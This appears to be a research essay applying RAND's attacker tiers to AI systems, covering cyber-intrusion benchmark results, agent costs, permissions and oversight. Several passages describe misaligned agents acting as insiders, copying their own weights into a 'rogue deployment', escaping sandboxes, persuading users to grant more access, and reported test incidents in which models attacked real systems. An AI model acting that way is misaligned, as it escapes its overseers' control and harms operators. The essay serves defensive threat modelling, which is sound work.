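A system can also perform at one level but need a user from another level to start it. The think tank expected the first of these agents to require tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100 processors, the kind that data centres use for AI. If the underlying model had ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), probably only institutions capable of OC4 or OC5 operations could start one. If the agent were cheaper to run, criminal syndicates could too. That barrier may not last. The think tank cites evidence that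 a single gaming graphics card can run models equal to the best of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The think tank also estimated when such agents might become feasible. It used the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its rough target was one month of expert work, or about 192 hours. It then extended two existing trends.

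| Trend | Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, measured by the evaluation group METR | 6 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | about 7 months | 4.9 | late 2028 |
| Cyber tasks, measured by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) | about 8 months | 7.2 | spring 2030 |

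The think tank called this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If a real campaign needs a horizon of six months, the window shifts to between 2030 and early 2032. A 50% success rate is also a lenient standard for steps that an attacker can attempt only once, such as using an exploit that would alert the victim if it failed. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon drops from over six hours to 55 minutes, and on the same trend the horizon reaches one month around mid-2030. But an attacker searching for a flaw can fail a hundred times in private with little consequence, so an unreliable system could become dangerous sooner than its horizon suggests.

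Evidence that the forecast might be too slow appeared within weeks. In March the think tank had written that AI systems could not yet automate a sophisticated operation from end to end. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help (reported in Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Anterola and colleagues collected successive models' results on this exercise.

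| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No model from before 2026 had finished the exercise. In an earlier round of testing, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 out of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and Anterola and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's two successes are consistent with a success rate of roughly 3% to 56%. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the ranking of the two models is less certain than their improvement over earlier models.

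These results do not amount to OC3. The institute stressed that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and the March definition requires success against well-defended ones over a much longer period. The number of steps completed can't be converted directly into hours of expert work, so the results can't be placed exactly on the forecast's curve. They do make the forecast's later date look cautious. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, though its lead in finding flaws was less clear. A seven-month lead across all the necessary skills would bring the forecast's window forward to between early 2028 and late 2029.

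Anterola and colleagues propose that any model whose rate of complete intrusions in the exercise is distinguishable from zero should trigger stronger safeguards. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of the statistical range for that rate to be above zero. With their method, however, a single success raises the lower end above zero, so one lucky run is enough. A cautious regulator might accept that, but it makes the rule stricter than they suggest.

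A performance grade also depends on what the testers supply. GPT-4o had 10 million tokens for each attempt, and every other model in the table had 100 million. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The testers also fix how the model first enters the network, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would find its own way in. The web-design company's agent might earn its OC3 grade in a laboratory that pays for unlimited computing but fall well short of it on $6,000 of credit.

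### The starting position

A starting grade covers the affordances a system has when its deployment begins, which its operators can look up in their own records. It can rise or fall independently of the other two grades, as a few changes at the web-design company show.

| What happens | User grade | Performance grade | Starting grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal syndicate steals the employee's login | rises from OC1 to OC3 | unchanged | unchanged |
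| The supplier replaces the model with a stronger one | unchanged | may rise | unchanged |
| The company starts a new deployment with $500,000 of cloud credit | unchanged | unchanged, if the laboratory test already allowed as much computing | rises |

The company's usual paperwork might record only one of these changes. A supplier's notice of a new model doesn't cover the cloud budget, and an accountant who approves more credit has no reason to think about attackers.

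### Reading one grade as another

Suppose the company's insurer asks how dangerous the agent is, and the manager answers "OC1" because only a junior employee uses it. The insurer then recommends protection against amateurs. That would be too little even if the employee were the attacker, because the agent can do OC3 work for the employee. If the agent is misaligned and acts against the company, the employee's skill and savings are irrelevant.

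The opposite mistake is to read the performance grade as a list of what the agent has. A security team that hears "OC3" may prepare for an intruder with $1 million and a network of attack servers, but the agent starts with neither. It can't buy a $500,000 exploit, although it might be able to write one. The team could spend its budget guarding against purchases the agent can't make and overlook the rented server the agent already controls.

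A low performance grade can mislead more dangerously. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated intrusion and never finished. A model at that level looks safe to anyone who reads only the test results. But many steps in an intrusion are for gaining access that an administrator already has. If a hosting company gives the same model an administrator's password for 400 customers' servers, the model can skip those steps.

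Published work also substitutes one kind of grade for another. To estimate the harm from AT3 attackers who use Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues needed the chance that such an attack succeeds. They used 60%, because the model completed 6 of 10 intrusions on a simulated network with a fixed way in. They treated this measure of the model's performance as the success rate of human criminals who use it against real companies. When they instead multiplied other researchers' estimates of the chance of getting through each phase of a ransomware attack, they got 8.4%. They present the sevenfold gap as an open question. The simulated network's weak defences could explain some of it, as could the use of ransomware figures for a different kind of attack.

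None of the schemes described here grades a starting position. Goemans and colleagues treat affordances such as a computing budget and internet access as conditions that testers should set realistically when they measure a model. Anterola and colleagues grade the ways of releasing a model, from internal use only to open weights, but those grades describe who can reach the model rather than the resources it can reach. The March 2026 definition applies RAND's tiers to an AI system's performance.

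Zhang's profile comes closest, even though it describes people. Three of its six attributes concern skill, knowledge and organisation, and a fourth concerns time. The other two, infrastructure and money, are holdings. Zhang separates what an actor controls now (infrastructure) from what it could acquire (with money), a distinction that suits software well. Zhang also separates infrastructure that somebody else can take away from infrastructure that the actor fully controls. The agent's rented server is the first kind, because the company can cancel it. The $6,000 of credit counts as money, and the agent could turn it into more servers before anyone cancelled anything.

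## Describing an AI system's starting position in RAND's terms

The first assumption behind RAND's tiers is that a defender can list an attacker's resources beforehand. This should be easy when the attacker is an AI system, because its operator can look up most of its resources. RAND defines the tiers using six main factors, each of which has a rough counterpart in an AI deployment.

| RAND's ingredient | Counterpart in an AI deployment | Record that would show it |
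|---|---|---|
| People | instances (copies of the system) that can run at once | limit on simultaneous sessions, session logs |
| Skill | the model's capability | test reports for the exact version in use |
| Time | permitted length of a run and of the deployment, and working speed | time limits, expiry dates of credentials, timed tests |
| Budget | spending limit and computing allowance | billing account, computing quotas |
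| Infrastructure | tools and machines | tool configuration, list of machines |
| Prior access | credentials, network reach, access to its own weights | account roles, network rules, access logs, records of permission changes |

Proposals for outside scrutiny already cover some of these records. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check how agents obtain computing credentials, which systems and data the agents can reach, which tools and websites their configurations allow, and who approves any increase in access.

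The state help that RAND includes in its top two tiers would normally have no counterpart unless a state ran the AI system.

### People and skill

The number of instances is easy to find but hard to interpret. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). That is about 30 times OC5's 1,000 people.

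Many of those agents may have been idle. Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that applied to all 30,000, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. But an agent pursuing its own goal would have no reason to wait for instructions, so all 30,000 could be working in the case a defender worries about. The limit on simultaneous instances is therefore a safer figure to use than the average number working.

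The larger problem is deciding which instances belong to the same attacker. RAND's ten OC3 professionals all work on one operation, while thousands of agents at a company work on unrelated tasks for different people. The agents form one workforce only if they share a goal and can coordinate, for example through a common message board or folder. When Anthropic reviewed the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests, it found that each involved a single instance that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The right entry under "people" for each of those operations was therefore one, however many copies the company was running elsewhere.

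Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. RAND's OC4 team of 100 includes specialists in recruiting informants and in physical operations. A hundred copies of a model can take on different roles, but none of them can physically enter a site.

RAND describes skill as a quality of the people, as in "experienced professionals". The description of an AI system needs a separate line for skill, because an operator can double the number of instances without changing the model. The test report has to match the system's safeguards as well as its version. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, the models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and automatic filters used on Anthropic's public products, so a report on the public product would have described a more restricted system than the one tested.

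### Time and budget

RAND measures time by the calendar, from several days at OC1 to years at OC5. An AI deployment has two durations to consider, because a single run may stop after an hour while the deployment continues for months. If an agent can save notes that the next run will read, it can spread one operation over many runs, so the length of the deployment is the better figure. If nothing carries over between runs, the length of a single run is the one to use.

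Working speed complicates the comparison with human time. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This is total effort, and much of it could come from agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show that one agent finishes a week's work in a day. Some steps in an attack also can't be hurried, such as waiting for an employee to open a deceptive email. An operator can record the permitted time in days and put the results of timed tests beside it, without multiplying the two.

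The budget line has to list computing and cash separately. In the summer of 2026, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted part of the analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of a model over the internet. That is 40 times the OC2 budget and well within OC3. The work consisted largely of reading transcripts, so even an ordinary project can have a computing budget as large as a crime syndicate's budget. But credits that pay only for a model's output can't be used to bribe an employee or buy a software flaw from a broker.

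Computing also overlaps with two other ingredients, since it pays for both the number of instances and the hours they work:

computing cost = instances × hours per instance × cost per hour

In one Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents worked a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, OC3's $1 million would buy about 44,000 hours of agent work, while ten people working full time for four months supply about 7,000. The comparison is rough because the hourly cost varies with the model and the task, but it shows why an operator shouldn't treat people, time and budget as independent facts about an AI system. A cap on computing limits the number of instances and their hours together. Without one, the operator has to rely on separate limits on instances and hours.

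### Infrastructure and prior access

RAND uses "infrastructure" to mean things built for attacking, such as servers that hide their owner's identity or a stock of unpublished software flaws. An AI agent more often has the equipment of an office worker or programmer: a browser, a virtual machine, and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A capable agent could use this equipment to build attack tools, but the equipment usually belongs to the operator, who can inspect it or switch it off.

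Agents in the same company may also have different equipment. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic confines only some of its internal agents to sandboxes. A single entry for "the company's agents" would hide the difference between a sandboxed agent and one with free access to an engineer's machine.

Prior access fits AI systems least well, because it depends on the target. A coding agent at a bank has insider access to the bank but not to a hospital. RAND didn't face this problem because all the attackers it considered were after an AI company's secrets. An AI system's inventory should list access to its operator separately from access to everyone else.

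An AI system's starting position against its operator most closely matches that of RAND's insider, such as a senior member of the research team. RAND puts insiders in OC3, even though they have much less money and expertise than the ten-person syndicates in that tier, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat this reasoning, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. An OC3 mark for access therefore reflects the investment needed for defence and doesn't imply that the insider has a syndicate's resources.

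Companies are granting this kind of access quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it had made its developers more productive.

An AI agent's access to its own weights has no human equivalent. Most agents don't need this access, because they can run on a server without being able to read the file that contains the model. An agent that can read the file already has the access that RAND's attackers are trying to gain. If it can also copy the file and has the computing power to run it, it could start what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

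### Three example systems

The three systems below are invented, but their holdings are of familiar kinds.

- A furniture shop has a **chat assistant** that answers customers' questions. It has no tools and no memory of earlier conversations, and each conversation ends after 30 minutes.
- A payroll software company has a **coding agent** with a shell on one rented virtual machine. It can read and change the company's code repository, where it also keeps notes between runs. It can start up to four helpers, each run lasts up to eight hours, and the deployment lasts three months.
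- An AI developer has **200 research agents** that run for a year. They share one service account, which is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Through it they can use a training cluster, edit training code and read model weights.

RAND's figures are rough upper limits, so each entry in the table has the lowest tier whose description covers it.

| Ingredient | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Research agents |
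|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 instance per conversation: OC1 | up to 5 instances: OC3 | 200 instances: OC5 |
| Time | 30 minutes: OC1 | 8 hours a run: OC1; 3 months with saved notes: OC3 | 1 year: OC4 |
| Budget | under $1 of computing per conversation: OC1 | $8,000 of computing: OC2 | $8 million of computing: OC4 |
| Infrastructure | none: OC1 | 1 virtual machine with ordinary tools: OC2 | large cluster, no attack servers: OC4 by size alone |
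| Prior access to the operator | none: OC1, OC2 or OC3 | code repository: OC3, as an insider | training code and weights: OC3, as an insider |
| Prior access to anyone else | none: OC1, OC2 or OC3 | none: OC1, OC2 or OC3 | none: OC1, OC2 or OC3 |
| Skill | recorded separately | recorded separately | recorded separately |

The chat assistant is the simplest to describe. The shop may hold 500 conversations at once, but the copies can't exchange messages or leave notes for one another, so each is assessed separately. A lack of prior access doesn't help determine its tier, because RAND describes external attackers in all three of the lowest tiers as lacking it.

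The coding agent's ratings range from OC1 to OC3. Its five instances rate as OC3 only because RAND's scale jumps from one person to ten. If the company deleted the agent's notes file after every run and the agent had nowhere else to leave notes, its available time would fall from three months to eight hours.

The research agents' most dangerous resource, their access to the weights, has the lowest tier. It is rated OC3 because RAND puts insiders there, while the number of agents is rated OC5. Someone who skims the column for the highest tier would worry about the number of agents, but one agent with permission to copy the weights could do more harm than 199 without it.

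The shared account makes the entry for access worse, because if one of the 200 tasks requires reading the weights, all 200 agents can read them. The access log may also show only that the account opened a file, not which agent opened it. Separate accounts would leave the headcount and budget unchanged but greatly reduce what each agent could reach.

### Frameworks built on affordances and permissions

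Several researchers have described AI deployments without reference to human attackers, and their frameworks cover matters that RAND's ingredients omit. In their 2025 playbook, Stix and colleagues recommend examining a system's affordances, its permissions and its deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it works. They chose these because operators can change them today, whereas researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

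An AI system's context matters even when its resources are the same. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI system that only transliterates archive documents with one that helps select targets. Both could have the same computing budget, number of instances and running time, so their descriptions in terms of RAND's ingredients would be identical. The playbook classes only the targeting system as a high-stakes deployment. It also suggests treating AI research and development as high-stakes, which would cover the 200 research agents. RAND could leave out context because it had already fixed what was at stake.

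RAND has no separate entry for permissions either. It hardly needs one for human intruders, who have no permissions, but an AI agent usually has several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives executing code, making financial transactions, opening online accounts and communicating with other systems as examples. Opening accounts is hard to place among RAND's ingredients because it isn't yet money, a machine or access, but could lead to any of them.

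Permissions can also be much more specific than a list of tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limiting an agent to specific operations, such as reading particular rows of a database. It also proposes "meta-permissions", which control what permissions an agent may grant to other agents when it delegates work. In the payroll company's inventory, the coding agent can start four helpers. A meta-permission would determine whether they get write access to the whole repository or only to the files they need.

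In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break down and balance difficult aims, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
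|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models resemble the furniture shop's assistant and the payroll company's agent. The one with tools scores higher on three of the four scales, but the underlying models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do write, however, that one model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools, so they call the profiles "dynamic".

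Their efficacy scale combines how much an agent can change with where it acts: in a simulation, in a "mediated" environment, where it affects the world only through people, or in a physical one. The scale captures the influence of the chat assistant, which has no tools but talks to customers who can act on what it writes. RAND's inventory misses this because it includes neither an audience nor the audience's trust. Stix and colleagues raise the related possibility that an advanced system could persuade poorly informed users to give it more affordances.

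The scale fits the coding agent less well. None of the three environments quite describes a live payroll server, which isn't a simulation and which the agent can change without a human intermediary or a robot arm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude with tools as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some ability to affect the world directly through software. For security purposes, that direct route should be a separate category.

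For an autonomous system, another missing fact is how closely anyone is watching it. A policy can promise human oversight that hardly takes place. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. An inventory that lists "human review" should therefore give the share of transcripts that people read.

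These frameworks don't measure the quantity of a system's resources. None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales counts instances or money, so one research agent and 200 copies of it could get the same profile. The playbook covers whether an affordance is necessary and what actions it could enable, but it sets no tiers for the amount. A useful description of a starting position needs RAND's numbers as well as the context, the enforced permissions and how much oversight there actually is.

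### When operators do not know what they have granted

Everything so far assumes that the operator's records are right. A sceptic could object that operators often don't know what they have granted, so the inventory is partly wrong. At the payroll company, the operator listed the agent's access as "code repository". But an old settings file in the repository may contain the password to the customer database, and the build server may automatically run whatever code the agent submits, using credentials that the agent was never given. Either kind of access would have existed from the first day without appearing in the inventory.

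Good evidence supports the objection. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that AI developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing use. They also describe an exercise in March 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The monitoring missed calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts) entirely, so a count of instances based on its records would have been too low.

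Mistakes about access can be more serious, as when Anthropic tested models on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but had a live connection. Later reviews can also miss cases. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access but missed a separate batch, which contained another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that staff don't always know which safeguards an agent has when they start it.

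These errors in the inventory matter more for access than for budget. RAND's budget limits are at least ten times apart, so an operator who records $8,000 instead of the true $9,500 still has the right tier. But a single wrong network rule can connect a system listed as having "no outside connection" to the whole internet. An operator with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking credentials and network reach.

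The check has to include practical tests, because a configuration file shows only what somebody meant to allow. Charnock and colleagues suggest instructing capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes a company actually uses, and measuring how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. Evaluators could also test whether an agent can obtain credentials or computing power beyond what its task requires. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew in September 2026, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of agents' security controls and permissions.

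For an entry nobody has tested, "unknown" is more accurate than "none". A team that reads "network access: none" may take it as fact and decide not to monitor the connection.

RAND's first assumption is therefore reasonable for an AI system's money, machines and instance limits if the operator keeps track of them, but it is reasonable for access only after testing. Even then, the inventory needs a date, because companies keep changing what their agents can use. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. The payroll company would have to repeat the assessment if it gave the coding agent a second repository, even if the model, budget and number of helpers stayed the same.

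## Why one scale fits human attackers better than AI systems

RAND's second assumption is that an attacker's resources rise together, so an attacker with more money also has more people, more time and better infrastructure. The payroll company's coding agent and the AI developer's research agents don't fit that pattern, because each had resources in three different tiers. This matters only if it stops a defender from ranking attackers.

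### When one profile outranks another

A resource profile lists how much of each ingredient an attacker has. One profile outranks another if it is at least equal on every ingredient and higher on at least one, a relation mathematicians call dominance. An OC4 operation outranks an OC2 operation because it has more people, time, money and infrastructure, and no less of any other ingredient.

Some attackers can't be ranked against each other. A skilled burglar without tools has more skill than a clumsy burglar with a key, but less access, so neither outranks the other overall. A householder may still fear one of them more, but only after deciding how much skill a key is worth for a particular door.

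A single scale can order attackers without loss only if their profiles form a chain, meaning that of any two different profiles, one outranks the other. When neither profile outranks the other, the scale still puts both attackers in the same tier or one in a higher tier. That placement depends on weighting some ingredients more heavily than others, and a reader who sees only the tiers can't tell how they were weighted.

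Chains are rare unless the ingredients tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a defender grades five ingredients from 1 to 5, which allows 3,125 profiles. The longest possible chain contains only 21 of them, because it runs from all 1s to all 5s and rises by at least one grade at each step. If the grades varied independently and were equally common, one attacker would match or beat another on a given ingredient 60% of the time, and on all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Since either attacker could be the stronger one, the defender could rank about 16% of pairs, after subtracting identical pairs so they aren't counted twice. In the other 84%, as with the two burglars, each attacker would beat the other on at least one ingredient.

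### Why human attackers come close to a chain

A human attacker's other resources depend on money, which pays for people and their time and for renting or building infrastructure. A gang that steals $1 million can hire more people, but it loses them if the money runs out. Even a poor state has to pay for a strong hacking force. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea puts 10 to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, into cyber operations.

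RAND's definitions show how closely money and labour rise together across the tiers. Dividing each tier's budget by its hours of work gives an implied price per skilled hour. RAND gives most durations in words such as "several weeks", so the hours below are assumptions, based on 8-hour days, 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

| Tier | Assumed labour | Hours | Budget | Implied price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
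| OC1 | 1 person for 5 days | 40 | $1,000 | $25 |
| OC2 | 1 person for 6 weeks | 240 | $10,000 | $42 |
| OC3 | 10 people for 6 months | 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| OC4 | 100 people for 1 year | 200,000 | $10 million | $50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people for 3 years | 6 million | $1 billion | $167 |

The budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, while the price per hour varies by a factor of less than seven. On another reading of the durations, where the amateur works for two weeks and the OC5 operation lasts only two years, the price still varies by a factor of only 20, from $12.50 to $250 per hour.

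These prices are about the right size, although they aren't wages, since a hobbyist works for nothing and part of any budget pays for servers and software flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, put the cost of a professional penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, at $60 an hour. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) uses a billing rate of $150 for a junior tester. Both figures fall within the table's range.

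Anyone who knows a human operation's budget can therefore guess its hours of labour to within a factor of a few, so RAND loses fairly little by reducing several ingredients to one number. One number still misses some differences between human attackers. For example, neither of Zhang's two fictional human profiles, the radicalised researcher and the small criminal group, outranks the other. Money is also an unreliable way to get access, which some people have simply because they work for the target.

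### What an hour of agent work costs

The price of AI labour varies much more. Lin and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in the same university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission. They ran their own system, ARTEMIS, in two set-ups. The cheaper one cost about $18 an hour and outscored half of the professionals, although only 55% of the weaknesses it reported were valid. The more expensive one cost $59 an hour and came second overall, and 82% of its reports were valid. At the end of 2025, an agent that could compete with the best humans in the study cost almost as much as they did.

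Some results from 2026 are far cheaper. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, agent software running Claude Opus 4.8 found 31 confirmed weaknesses on a practice network for $112.40. The paper estimates that a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours for the same coverage. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, collects two more cases from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. It cost $1.73 for GPT-5.5 to solve a reverse-engineering puzzle that had taken an expert about 12 hours. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, took eight hours to turn the public details of a Chrome browser fix into a working attack. The work needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and would have cost $20.40 at list prices.

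| Work | Cost | Divided by | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, more expensive set-up | n/a | hours the agent ran | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, cheaper set-up | n/a | hours the agent ran | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on a practice network | $112.40 | 8 to 16 hours for a junior tester | $7 to $14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Chrome attack | $20.40 | 8 hours the agent ran | $2.55 |
| GPT-5.5, reverse-engineering puzzle | $1.73 | 12 hours for an expert | $0.14 |

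The rows aren't strictly comparable. Some figures are per hour of the agent's own time, and others are per hour a human would need. The last two rows each report a single success, and the practice network was built to be vulnerable.

It is fairer to compare prices for the same work. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, cost $0.28. The price of the same result differed 45-fold, whereas RAND's implied price for human labour varies less than sevenfold between a hobbyist and a superpower.

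With prices this low and variable, a budget no longer indicates a headcount. At GLM-5.3-Flash's $2.55 an hour, OC1's $1,000 buys about 390 hours of agent work, more than the 240 hours assumed for an OC2 hacker. An operator could use those hours to run one instance non-stop for 16 days or 100 instances for nearly four hours. The second option combines OC4's headcount with OC1's budget and time, which an employer could hardly do by recruiting 100 human hackers for an afternoon.

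Headcount can also change from minute to minute. ARTEMIS started and stopped helpers during its run, with an average of 2.8 running at once and a peak of 8. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect processing power to replace human limits as the main constraint on sophisticated attacks, which would let one operator attack many targets at once.

An extra instance is worth less than an extra professional, however, so a defender who treats 100 instances as 100 experts will overestimate what they can do. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens used in an attempt adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Its attempts were also too cheap to use up a large budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they averaged about $10 and never reached $60, so OC3's $1 million would pay for more than 16,000 of them.

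Agents may also be expensive when the work is hard. AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated intrusion would take an expert 20 hours. It put the cost of an attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, but neither model finished. Crosley notes that AISI has published no price for a completed run, and estimates a few hundred dollars for Mythos Preview because its list price per token was five times Opus's. At $425 a run (five times $85) and six successes in ten, each completed intrusion would cost about $710, or $35 for each hour of expert work it replaced, which is within RAND's implied range for humans.

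Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, objects that the well-known graphs of agents completing ever longer tasks leave out what the work costs. Longer tasks can cost more even as token prices fall, because they use more tokens. Willison (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 20% less than their predecessors, but a task that needs twice the tokens would still cost more. If agent labour on the hardest operations ends up at human prices, the amount of labour an attacker can use on them will again depend on its money. Even then, an operator could spend the same budget on running one instance for a year or a thousand instances for a morning.

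### The insider exception

RAND's scale already includes one kind of attacker that doesn't fit a single ranking, the insider. A disgruntled researcher at an AI company has access that an OC2 hacker outside it lacks, but the hacker has the skill and the servers, so neither outranks the other. RAND nevertheless places the researcher a tier higher, in OC3, because of what it costs to defend against insiders.

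That reason is about the defender's spending, while the rest of the scale ranks attackers by their resources. Placing insiders in OC3 also breaks RAND's rule that each tier includes the abilities of the tiers below, since a researcher who has never attacked a computer can't do everything an OC2 hacker can. RAND scores each attack by whichever member of the tier is best at it, so OC3 becomes a composite attacker with an insider's access and a crime syndicate's skill, and SL3 combines the measures against both.

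Access alone can let someone do great damage, without a syndicate's budget or a stock of secret software flaws. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had legitimate control of its fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

An attacker with access can also have any amount of other resources. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers acknowledge they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The insider in RAND's OC3 tier has few resources apart from access, but one backed by a state would belong in a higher tier. Insiders can therefore belong to several tiers.

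Many AI systems start in that position. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider by authorised access and by actions that do damage, intentionally or not. Its examples come from the US military, whose GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on the platform may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data, and other AI models run on classified networks. Most of the government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover these systems.

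Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as combining an insider's access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale. But an agent can't plug in a USB stick, follow an employee through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps.

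These differences affect the cost of defence, which is RAND's only reason for putting insiders in OC3. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents acting at scale could overwhelm labour-intensive insider defences. Requiring a second party to approve sensitive actions works because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may share a blind spot, so the company may have to pay a human reviewer. Other defences get cheaper because an operator can record every command an agent runs and cancel its credentials in seconds. RAND's experts estimated the cost of stopping human insiders, and that estimate could be too high or too low for AI systems.

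### The coding agent against a hacker

The payroll company's coding agent is a good test case because its budget is close to an OC2 hacker's. Suppose both are attacking the company.

| Ingredient | Coding agent | OC2 hacker | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | up to 5 instances | 1 person | agent |
| Time | 3 months, with saved notes | several weeks | agent |
| Budget | $8,000 of computing | up to $10,000 | hacker |
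| Infrastructure | 1 rented machine with ordinary tools | personal attack infrastructure | hacker |
| Prior access | can read and change the company's code | none | agent |
| Skill | depends on the model | broadly capable | unknown without tests |

Neither the agent nor the hacker outranks the other, because each already leads on at least one item in the list. Better information about the agent's skill wouldn't change that. Adding physical presence to the list would give the hacker another lead. If the target were a hospital where neither has access, the agent would lose its lead on access but stay ahead on people and time.

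The company could make the pair rankable by taking away the agent's helpers, notes and access to the code, but this would make it useless as a coding agent. The agent would then lead on none of the resources, and the hacker would outrank it unless the agent had more skill.

If the company insists on a single tier, it will make a mistake that depends on which tier it picks. Suppose it borrows the security levels that RAND wrote for protecting model weights. Grading the agent by its money gives OC2, which points to SL2. RAND says that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders and that they are among the biggest risks remaining at that level. The agent is an insider, so the company would have chosen its defences from a level that doesn't cover this threat.

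Grading the agent by its access puts it at OC3, which points to SL3. That level includes an insider threat programme and strict controls on sensitive actions, both of which would help. It also includes frequent searches of the premises for intruders, which would do nothing against the agent. Grading by access is the safer mistake because it wastes money but leaves no obvious gap. But a small company may not be able to afford SL3, and could get more protection by limiting what the agent can change without approval.

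### When a single scale is enough

RAND knowingly simplified its scale by choosing fixed levels, even though general security frameworks had been moving towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That approach suits a company that risks only its own money. But RAND argues that without a common reference, companies can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of strong security, which is a problem when the public would bear some of the harm from a theft.

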